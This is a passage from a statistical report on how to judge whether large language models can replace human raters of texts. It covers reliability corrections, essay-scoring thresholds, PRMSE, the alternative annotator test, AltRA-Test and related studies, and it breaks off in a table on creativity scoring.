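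The result depends heavily on the estimate of human reliability, which is often rough. The students in Raina and colleagues' study rated analyses of only 22 cases. If one student's true reliability were 0.20 instead of 0.09, GPT-5.5's corrected correlation would be 0.50. If it were 0.03, the corrected correlation would be 1.13, which is impossible. Alpha may also be too low an estimate for this purpose. It falls when some students rate more harshly than others, but a student who is equally harsh on every text does not weaken the correlation with the students' average. The real cap would then be higher than 0.48, and the corrected correlations would be lower.

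The formula also assumes that human disagreement is random and that human agreement reflects the truth. If the students and GPT-5.5 all rated longer analyses higher, the correction would count that preference as part of the true score. If poets disagree about a poem because their tastes differ, dividing by the cap treats those differences as mistakes.

Comparing an LLM with people is also fair only if both figures are corrected or both are uncorrected. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency ratings from 80 trained raters. Their average was so reliable that the cap was 0.99, but a single rater correlated only about 0.6 with it. The automated scorer's corrected figure was 0.83, and the paper warns against mistaking this for a level that people reach.

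### Coefficients that depend on the texts

Some reliability coefficients mostly reflect the texts being scored, even though they seem to describe the LLM judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu built each answer to contain a random selection of them, so the correct score for every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained.

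On the 180 answers with usable output, Claude was wrong about 4.72% of the claims. Nearly all its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

Zhu then computed KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores. With K items, it is:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

KR-20 is high when answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others too. It was 0.522 for Claude's judgments and 0.523 for the correct ones. Even a judge that made no errors would have scored only 0.523, so Claude's 0.522 does not measure its reliability as a judge.

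The near-match was partly luck. If Claude's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47, but they clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 also depended on how much the answers varied in quality. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set of answers had about the same KR-20 (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate on a less varied set (0.451).

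The other coefficients that compare raters also depend on how much the texts vary. Suppose a rater's random errors have a variance of 0.5. The ICC for consistency is 0.80 if the true scores have a variance of 2, but only 0.20 if their variance is 0.125, as it might be in a shortlist of equally polished stories. The rater is equally accurate in both cases. A good judge of similar texts can therefore fail a fixed standard such as "reliability above .70" while a worse judge of varied texts passes it.

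Zhu recommends also computing each coefficient on the correct scores, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a claim. This is practical for science answers with a checklist, but nobody has correct scores for the originality of a story. A researcher comparing two LLM judges of stories should therefore at least give both the same stories.

### Comparison with agreement among people

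Comparing an LLM with people on the same texts avoids much of this problem. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLMs as judges of 1,994 answers that AI systems had given to factual and technical questions. Three trained raters compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of these raters was 0.801, which served as the human benchmark.

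Han and colleagues first required an LLM's scores to correlate at least .80 with the average score from three people, and 36 models met this requirement. They then averaged each LLM's kappa with the three people and compared it with the kappas between people. They called an LLM "human-like" if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average and "super-consistent" if it was more than one standard deviation above. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent. The other nine did not agree closely enough with the people to be either. GPT-4o, one of the nine, correlated .82 with the people's average score, but its average kappa was only 0.73.

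The benchmark is useful, but its "human-like" and "super-consistent" labels are not very reliable. They depend on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three human raters. GPT-4.5 was labeled human-like with a kappa of 0.806, and Bagel-34B was labeled super-consistent with a nearly identical 0.804. It was also much easier to agree on this task than on the quality of a poem, because every judge was given the correct answer.

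An LLM that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is about as accurate as one person, not as accurate as a panel. Suppose that two people's ratings correlate .50 and that their errors are unrelated. Each person's ratings then correlate √.50, or .71, with the true score. If an LLM's ratings also correlate .50 with a person's, and its errors are unrelated to that person's, its correlation with the true score is .50/.71, which is again .71. If the LLM shares people's errors, its correlation with the true score is lower.

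A flawless LLM would correlate .71 with each person in this example, compared with .50 between people. Unusually high agreement with people can therefore be a sign of accuracy, but it can also occur when an LLM always chooses the majority's answer and misses the point that a dissenting rater noticed. Han and colleagues say their benchmark cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The next section covers the alternative annotator test and its successors, which formalize the comparison with individual raters.

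### Thresholds in automated essay scoring

Testing companies faced these questions long before LLMs, because they have used computer programs to score essays for decades. Many follow guidelines from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise the three thresholds that testers commonly take from them:

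- QWK or correlation between automated and human scores: at least .70.
- Fall in QWK compared with the agreement between two people: less than .10.
- Difference between the automated and human averages: less than .15 of a standard deviation.

The .70 threshold was chosen because its square is about one half, which means the automated scores account for roughly half the variance in human scores. Meeting this convention doesn't show that scores are accurate enough for a particular decision. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still uses .70 as the threshold for acceptable agreement and adds .80 for strong agreement.

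An LLM can have a high QWK and still exceed the limit on the difference in averages. Suppose that human and LLM scores both have a standard deviation of 2 points and correlate at .95, but the LLM's scores are 1 point higher on average. QWK is then 2 × 3.8 / (4 + 4 + 1), or .84, which counts as strong, but the averages differ by half a standard deviation, more than three times the limit.

Noisy human scores can make the .70 threshold impossible to meet. If an LLM's scores are checked against one person's and that person's reliability is below .49, even a flawless LLM will probably fail. Casabianca and colleagues therefore explore a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It estimates how much better the automated scores predict the true human score (the average over many possible raters) than giving every essay the same average score would:

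PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

Noise in the human ratings does not lower PRMSE, but estimating PRMSE requires some essays with two or more human ratings. PRMSE can also lead to a different conclusion than the usual statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a QWK of .86 and almost identical average human and automated scores, but a PRMSE of .25. The automated scores met the usual thresholds for use, yet their error was only a quarter lower than if everyone had been given the same score.

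*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies published or posted between January 2022 and August 2025. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many results fell below the .70 threshold. Agreement was usually higher on well-known public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. Some studies reported only their best result, so the published figures may overstate agreement. However, researchers most often tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old, so newer models may agree with human raters more closely.

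### Newer models and real coursework

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each assignment without seeing any marked examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose each model's prompt from 27 versions, then tested that prompt on the rest.

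The highest QWK for any model or combination of models was .62 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .35 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a study at Cambridge alone would have greatly overstated agreement. No model or prompt was best at every university. Giving the models the university's full marking rubric helped none of them and made Gemini's marks worse.

All three models kept their marks near the middle. On average, they and their combinations marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect marker, because assignments with extreme human marks are more likely to have been marked by someone unusually generous or harsh. But the LLMs' marks were also less spread out than the human ones, with standard deviations 46% to 83% as large.

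Choosing marks by QWK alone can favour less accurate ones, as attempts to correct Claude's marks show. Before any correction, Claude's QWK was .39 and its marks differed from the human ones by 7.4 points on average. Adding 3.9 points to every mark improved both figures, to .46 and 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK again, to .49, but increased the average error to 7.6 points, because it enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments.

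The models agreed with each other much better than they agreed with the universities' grades. Krippendorff's alpha among the three models was .77, and the ICC for their average was .91. All three graded too high or all three graded too low on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share errors, which is why averaging them brought no reliable gain over the best single model.

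Some of those shared errors could come from the human marks. Each assignment had only one final mark, so if a lecturer gave a good essay 10 points too few, three accurate LLMs would all appear too generous. Corsi and colleagues cite older British studies in which the correlation between two markers' scores ranged from .47 to .93, so such mistakes are likely. Several independent marks for each assignment would show how much of the disagreement came from the lecturers.

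### Agreement as evidence of validity

Agreement with competent raters is evidence that an LLM's scores are valid. If the scores were unrelated to essay quality, they would be unlikely to match those of several lecturers who marked independently. The evidence is stronger if the match holds across different kinds of essay, students and universities, because a scoring shortcut that works in one setting may fail in another.

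But an LLM can match human marks closely by using a shortcut. Suppose an LLM scored essays only by length, and length correlated .75 with lecturers' marks because better students wrote more. The LLM would meet the .70 threshold without assessing the arguments. Once students learned that longer essays got higher marks, weak students would pad theirs and the correlation would fall. Corsi and colleagues cite research from before LLMs in which automated scorers matched human marks while rewarding essay length and sophisticated vocabulary.

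One study measured 33 features of each assignment, including word count, sentence complexity and spelling or grammar errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the average of three LLMs' marks correlated reliably with 20. Averaging reduces noise, which makes correlations easier to detect and probably explains part of the gap. At Nottingham, the LLMs' marks were no more closely related to these features overall than the human marks were. The pattern still suggests that an LLM and a lecturer can give an essay the same mark for different reasons.

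Poor agreement doesn't prove that an LLM's scores are invalid either. In Rilke and Sliwka's typing experiment, GPT-5-mini's ratings differed from the supervisors' but were closer to the workers' actual results.

Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues' framework calls for evidence that the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, that scores relate sensibly to independent measures, that they generalize across tasks and versions of the test, and that they have acceptable consequences for different groups of students. Their specific guidelines are for automated scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests, so meeting the thresholds does not by itself justify using an LLM as the only rater. To find out which qualities of a text affect an LLM's scores, researchers need a different kind of study, in which they change one quality at a time and compare how human and LLM scores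 respond.

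## Tests of whether an LLM can replace a human rater

Suppose an LLM's scores correlate .60 with the average of three teachers' scores. A school cannot tell from this number alone whether the LLM could take over some of the marking. If a fourth teacher's scores correlate .55 with the same average, the LLM looks like a good substitute, but if they correlate .80, it looks like a poor one. The .60 also comes from a limited sample of essays, so chance may explain part of any difference. The school has to compare the LLM with individual teachers on the same essays and allow for chance. It also has to decide how much worse than a teacher it will allow the LLM to be, given that the LLM costs far less.

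### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a procedure with a yes-or-no result. They recommend at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 rated texts. The steps are:

1. Leave out one rater. For each text, measure how close the LLM's score is to the remaining raters' scores, and how close the left-out rater's score is. With numerical scores, the measure is the square root of the average squared gap. With categories, it is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same category.
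2. Find the share of texts on which the LLM is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's share, because an LLM is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's share is reliably larger than the rater's reduced share. If it is, the LLM wins against that rater.
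5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests, since each one is another chance to win by luck.
6. Pass the LLM if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For example, suppose three trained teachers, Ann, Ben and Cara, give a story 2, 3 and 5, and an LLM gives it 3. When Ann is left out, the LLM's typical gap from Ben and Cara is 1.41 points and Ann's is 2.24, so the LLM is closer. When Ben is left out, the LLM ties with him because they gave the same score. When Cara is left out, the LLM's typical gap from Ann and Ben is 0.71 points and Cara's is 2.55, so the LLM is closer again.

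The comparisons over 100 stories might produce the following results. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the LLM if the LLM should not have won.

| Left out | LLM closer | Tie | Teacher closer | LLM's share | Teacher's share | p-value if ε = 0.15 | p-value if ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | .008 | .001 |
| Ben | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | .028 | .006 |
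| Cara | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | .75 | .50 |

Trained teachers count as skilled raters, so the allowance is 0.15. Calderon and colleagues correct for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with .009, the next with .018 and the largest with .027. Ann's .008 is below .009, but Ben's .028 is above .018, so the LLM beats only one of the three teachers and fails. Without the correction, every p-value below .05 would count as a win, and the LLM would beat both Ann and Ben and pass.

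If the school called the same teachers experts, the allowance would rise to 0.20, so the LLM would beat both Ann and Ben and pass. The allowance often matters this much in real data too. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four LLMs, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

Experts get the largest allowance because they are expensive, so the test is easiest to pass where human judgment is most skilled. Mistakes in expert work can also have serious consequences, and Calderon and colleagues accept a smaller allowance for that reason, or any other value that researchers can justify. Researchers should choose the value before they see the results. Passing the test does not mean that the LLM is as good as a person. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough stories, the LLM wins even if an expert is closer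 on 50 stories in 100 and the LLM on 40.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The prompts contained no scored examples. Two of the datasets contain images, which the open models could not process.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | LLMs that passed |
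|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | A review's opinion of the food, service, noise and ambience | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | How climate articles frame their subject | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | How two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
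| LGBTeen | Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts written for LLMs | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | What an abstract shape looks like | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

The LLMs passed in 25 of 56 cases. They did best at identifying the opinion expressed in a restaurant review, a task that requires little subjective judgment. On MT-Bench and SummEval, where experts judged the quality of longer texts, no model passed even with the largest allowance. On MT-Bench, this may be partly because each expert had judged only about 82 items.

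Results also varied between qualities of the same text. When Calderon and colleagues tested the four summary qualities in SummEval separately, five of the six models passed for coherence and three for relevance, but none passed for fluency.

Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped on SummEval. In repeated trials with 100 summaries, GPT-4o-mini then beat 77% of the raters on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%, so both passed. No model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. Newer models have since done better on SummEval.

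### The best possible judge

The advantage probability, which this report calls the advantage score, is the average of the LLM's shares across the left-out raters. In the example with three teachers, it is 0.67. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge would get a perfect score of 1 by always giving the mean of the raters' scores when the scores are numerical, or the majority's choice when the raters choose between categories.

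The proof for numerical scores relies on the fact that the mean of a set of numbers has a smaller total squared distance from them than any other number has. Ann, Ben and Cara's scores of 2, 3 and 5 have a mean of 3.33, whose total squared distance from the three scores is 4.67. For Cara's 5, the total is 13. Leaving Cara's score out of both totals does not change hers, because her distance from her own score is zero, but it lowers the mean's to 1.89, which widens the gap. The same argument works for any rater and any text.

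The theorem implies that "better than a human rater" in this test can only mean closer to the group's opinion than its individual members are. The ideal LLM just repeats that opinion. In the earlier example of a student who copied a story about a lighthouse, all three teachers gave the story a 5 for originality. An LLM that recognised the story and gave it a 1 would lose to every teacher, while one that missed the copying and gave it a 5 would tie with them all and get a perfect score.

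Calderon and colleagues argue that their test, unlike a correlation, can show that an LLM is a better alternative to human raters. It can show this for individual raters but not for the whole panel, because the test treats the panel's average as the best possible answer, even if that average contains errors that all the raters share.

When correct answers exist, researchers can adapt the test by measuring closeness to those answers instead of to the other raters, and setting the allowance to zero. Suppose an LLM scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The LLM beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so it fails. This version could show that an LLM is better than every rater on a panel.

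### Closeness without discrimination

On most of the ten datasets, the advantage score and the usual measure of agreement picked the same best model. On SummEval, they nearly reversed the order:

| LLM | Correlation with raters | Advantage score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
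| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Calderon and colleagues trace much of this to one quality, consistency, or whether a summary sticks to the facts in the article. The experts gave a 5 for consistency to 89% of the summaries, Mistral to 97%, and GPT-4o to only 34%. Mistral therefore matched the experts on most summaries and beat all three, with an advantage score of 0.87, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.62, so it was much better at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones. But it lost the comparison whenever it gave a 4 to a summary that all the experts had given a 5, and it beat none of them.

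GPT-4o is the better choice for an editor looking for inaccurate summaries, because a model that gives nearly everything a 5 will miss them. Calderon and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure reflects how close Mistral's scores are to the human scores, which a correlation does not. They also concede that a model that always answered 5 would pass their test, so they propose giving more weight to texts with rare scores. If 90 summaries deserve a 5 and ten deserve a 2, each of the ten counts nine times as much as each of the 90, and a model that always answers 5 loses on half of the total weight. Researchers who care only about the order of the texts can also convert all the scores to ranks before running the test.

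The scored examples that helped GPT-4o-mini pass on SummEval may have worked partly by teaching it the experts' scoring habits. With examples, it gave 84% of summaries a 5 for consistency, up from 31% without them. Its correlation with the experts on SummEval as a whole also rose, from 0.49 to 0.60, so it seems to have become a better judge as well.

Even when scores are not skewed, a model can also pass without discriminating between texts if the raters agree weakly. Let T be the variance due to real differences between texts and E the variance due to everything else. The average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same text is 2E. If a model gives every text the overall average score, its average squared difference from a rater's score is T + E. This is smaller than 2E when T is smaller than E, which is when a single rater's reliability is below .50.

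Creativity panels can easily fall below that level. The ten published poets in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had a panel reliability of .80, which implies only about .29 for one poet. If their ratings were normally distributed, a model that gave every poem the same score, the poets' overall average, would be closer to the other nine poets than the left-out poet was on about 62% of the poems. It would easily pass the test with a few hundred poems, although its scores would not distinguish good poems from bad ones. Anyone who uses the test on creative writing should therefore also report a correlation or use a statistic that corrects for chance.

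### Testing for equivalence

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The researchers replace one person on a panel with the LLM, recalculate alpha, and repeat this for each person in turn. If the panel agrees about as well with the LLM as without it, they treat the LLM as statistically indistinguishable from a human rater. They call this a statistical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a person.

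To define "about as well," the researchers split the human raters into two groups, calculate alpha for each, and use a fraction of the difference as the margin. They then run two one-sided tests on repeated random samples of the texts to check that the LLM neither lowers nor raises alpha by more than the margin. The LLM passes only if both p-values are below .05.

One study replaced human raters with GPT-4o mini on 100 films from MovieLens, a collection of viewers' ratings, and on 100 statements about COVID-19 that crowdworkers had rated for truthfulness. As a check, it also replaced people with random labels.

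| | Films | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, GPT-4o mini | .004 | .155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | .505 | .092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on films and failed on truthfulness. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the knowledge that fact-checking requires and to the model's tendency to avoid the extreme labels. The model did use the labels differently from people, but the test is weak evidence of a difference. Alpha was slightly higher with GPT-4o mini than without it, and the random labels came closer to passing than the model did. Replacing one of the panel's 43 people hardly changes alpha, whoever the replacement is. The margin also varied between runs by almost as much as its own size. Failing such a test means that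 the researchers could not establish equivalence, not that they found the LLM to be worse.

### AltRA-Test

An LLM can also fail an equivalence test by raising alpha too much. Suppose alpha is 0.60 for three human raters and rises to 0.66 when an LLM replaces one of them. If the margin is 0.04, the LLM fails, even if alpha rose because it made fewer mistakes than the person it replaced. A non-inferiority test has only a lower limit, so the LLM would pass if the researchers could be confident that alpha had not fallen below 0.56.

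*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests for non-inferiority, on the grounds that a cheaper rater needs only to be good enough. The team includes all three people who devised the alternative annotator test. Their new test needs only three ratings of each text, from anyone. It does not require the same people to rate many of the texts, a condition that crowdsourced datasets often fail to meet.

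The test draws a random sample of texts, allowing repeats, and picks three human ratings of each. It then replaces one of the three ratings of each text with the LLM's to make a mixed panel, and calculates alpha for the human and mixed panels. It repeats this hundreds of times. The LLM passes if the mixed panel's alpha, plus a margin, is higher than the human panel's in at least about 95% of the draws.

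The margin depends on how much the people disagree. For panels of three, it is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The LLM may increase disagreement by up to a tenth, so the margin is 0.01 when the human alpha is 0.90 and 0.08 when it is 0.20. It is small for precise tasks and larger for matters of taste, because people disagree more about taste.

Omar and colleagues chose the value 0.1 using simulated raters, for which they knew the correct answers. With 200 texts, the test passed 98% of simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 texts, it passed 88% of the more accurate ones. At the same rate of wrongly passing bad LLMs, it passed more good ones than either older test.

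The real data include one dataset with correct answers, a set of photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is reassuring about the test, although sorting photographs has little in common with judging prose.

The sliding margin causes a problem when human raters hardly agree. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Both of He and colleagues' datasets fall below that threshold, though the film dataset is only just below it.

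Models can pass replacement tests even when human raters barely agree with each other. On SOMOS, a set of ratings of synthetic speech with a human alpha of only 0.05, six of seven models passed the alternative annotator test and all seven passed AltRA-Test. Calderon and colleagues had expected very noisy raters to make the alternative annotator test, which they designed, hard to pass, because noise makes it harder to show a reliable win. But when people's ratings are close to random, almost any rater can replace a person, and doing so achieves little.

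### How often current models pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of material. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%). When each model used its best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts on the same dataset gives a model more chances to pass by luck. A majority vote over three prompts, which avoids selecting the best prompt, passed in 83.

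Whether an LLM passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every LLM passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none did on ratings of how lonely a text's writer was, which human raters agreed on almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.90). The totals also include the five datasets with a human alpha below 0.2, where passing means little because the human raters barely agreed.

Four of the datasets involve the quality or effect of a text:

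- **SummEval (quality of news summaries).** With their best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed, and the other nine models failed. In the default setting, putting Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65.
- **10k Prompts (quality of prompts).** Eight of 11 models passed with their best prompts.
- **MultiPref (which of two chatbot answers is better, and by how much).** People agreed weakly, with an alpha of 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33 in the default setting.
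- **Persuasion (how persuasive an argument is).** No model passed. Replacing one person in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

The success on SummEval is progress since 2025, when no model passed without scored examples. The failure on persuasion suggests that LLMs may also struggle to rate stories or essays, because persuasiveness, like creativity, depends on a text's effect on its readers. None of the 20 datasets contains ratings of creativity, student essays or written work products, so the pass rates cannot be generalized to these kinds of ratings. CreativityPrism, covered in the next section, applies the alternative annotator test to ratings of creativity.

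Whether an LLM passes also depends on the test. Omar and colleagues could run both AltRA-Test and the older alternative annotator test in 94 cases, and the two gave the same result in 68. Similar numbers of LLMs passed each test, 44 and 42, but they were often different LLMs. On a dataset about irony, nine LLMs passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On SummEval, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat every human rater in the older test but lowered the panel's alpha from 0.60 to about 0.51, a drop far too large to pass AltRA-Test. Its scores may have been close to the raters' without distinguishing well between summaries, as Mistral's were.

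### Subgroups of raters

An LLM can pass such a test by agreeing with the majority of a mixed panel. Omar and colleagues simulated panels in which a large group and a small group had different correct answers. LLMs that followed the large group usually passed, but those that followed the small group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if they applied its standard more accurately than its members did. If nine students and one published poet rated a set of poems, an LLM with the poet's taste would probably fail.

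Omar and colleagues also looked for this in DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four LLMs passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters. The researchers then ran the test separately in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

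These failures were narrow, and an LLM given 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance. They justify collecting more ratings from Latinx raters but do not prove that the models misjudge those raters' views. However, the pooled result did not reveal this possible problem, so researchers who need an LLM to reflect several groups have to test it against each group separately.

The same dataset shows how equivalence and non-inferiority tests can lead to different choices. Gemma 3 12B slightly raised the panel's agreement, so it failed He and colleagues' equivalence test (p = .08) but passed a non-inferiority version, which has no upper limit (p < .01). Someone who wants the most reliable safety labels should welcome the extra agreement. Someone studying how people differ over safety might prefer the stricter test, because a rater that always gives the typical answer makes opinion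 look more uniform than it is. Equivalence is also much harder to establish. In simulations of the equivalence version of Omar and colleagues' test, an LLM exactly as accurate as the people passed only 52% of the time with 300 texts.

### Variation across tasks

In an earlier and larger comparison, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) also found that results depended on the task. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and ran 11 LLMs on it. They measured agreement with the human ratings but did not test whether an LLM could replace a human rater. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on categorical ratings and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded scores.

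The results behind these averages vary widely by task. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 for deciding which of two answers followed an instruction better, but −0.24 on one set of safety ratings, which is worse than chance. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.78 for the quality of recipes, but at only 0.22 to 0.26 for the quality of replies in two sets of casual conversations. One person's scores correlated with the combined human score at about 0.6 on the conversations, much higher than GPT-4o's, and at 0.65 on the recipes, lower than GPT-4o's.

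In JUDGE-BENCH, every model agreed less with experts than with non-experts on graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that LLMs also pick up, but they call this speculative. The models also agreed poorly with people about how engaging a text was, which is probably the quality in the collection closest to what readers want from a story.

LLMs agreed with human raters more on text written by people than on text written by machines. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs favour machine-written text. Alternatively, the machine-written texts may have been more alike in quality, which would also lower the correlation. The two kinds of text came from different datasets with different tasks, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The models in JUDGE-BENCH are several generations old, and the newer ones in Omar and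 colleagues' study would probably score higher. The advice to validate an LLM on each task still holds, because even the newer models failed on about half of the tasks in that study.

### What a pass justifies

Passing one of these tests justifies replacing one member of the participating panel with the LLM, but not the whole panel, and only for the kind of text that panel rated. In the earlier worked example, where the LLM's ratings are systematically off by half a point, a panel of ten people has an expected squared error of 0.100. Replacing one person with the LLM lowers the error to 0.094, because averaging with the other nine people's ratings reduces the effect of the LLM's systematic error. Replacing all ten with runs of the LLM raises it to 0.27.

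Researchers usually run the test on a sample and then let the LLM rate the rest alone. Calderon and colleagues intend their test for this use, and write that researchers who have applied it can "confidently rely on the LLM's annotations". Relying on them is reasonable if one person would otherwise have rated each text, but not if the LLM is replacing the average rating of five experts.

Passing on one kind of text is also weak evidence that an LLM would pass on another. A publisher that receives poems, short stories and essays should test the LLM on each. Calderon and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing and reporting in how many areas the LLM passed.

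Finally, whether an LLM passes depends on who the human raters were. One variant of the alternative annotator test compares how closely the LLM and non-experts match a single expert's ratings. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make an LLM look good by picking careless non-experts, and that no statistical correction would fully prevent this. They ask researchers to describe their raters and publish the individual ratings. Omar and colleagues add that researchers should report the human alpha with every verdict, so that readers can see whether there was any agreement among the human raters for the LLM to preserve.

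## Whether LLMs and people see the same creativity

LLMs can rate the creativity of one-line ideas about as well as a single trained person, but results for stories conflict. In one 2026 study, ChatGPT replaced a judge on a panel rating short stories, and on average the panel stayed as consistent as before. In another, an LLM gave nearly every story full marks for creativity, and its scores for surprise were almost unrelated to readers' scores. The two studies used different models, raters, scales and stories, so the type of text is only one possible explanation for the conflicting results.

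### One-line ideas

Most of this research uses the alternate uses task, in which an answer is usually a few words long. Before LLMs, programs scored such answers by semantic distance. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear with, and measures the angle between two lists:

semantic distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

Semantic distance should score "hamster bed" higher than "footwear" as a use for a shoe, because people seldom mention shoes and hamsters together. It would also give a high score to an irrelevant answer such as "invoice". *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives* (Luchini, Moosa and colleagues) cites a study in which semantic distance correlated only .20 with people's originality ratings of single ideas. GPT-3 reached .70 with 20 rated examples in its prompt, and .81 after training on 27,217 rated ideas.

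When a model is trained on human scores, it predicts a score for each idea and is adjusted to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the human score. It therefore learns its raters' quirks, whereas a prompted scorer is given only a definition. Researchers then test the trained model on ideas they left out of training.

*Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* compared the trained scorers OCSAI and CLAUS with a prompted GPT-4 and shows how much the results vary. For the five of its eight datasets that had at least three human raters, it also checked how closely the scores of each rater, human or LLM, followed those of the panel as a whole.

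| Scorer | Type | Correlation with average human rating | Range across objects and studies | Weakest rater on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | GPT-4o mini, trained on rated ideas | .66 | .43 to .91 | 1 study of 5 |
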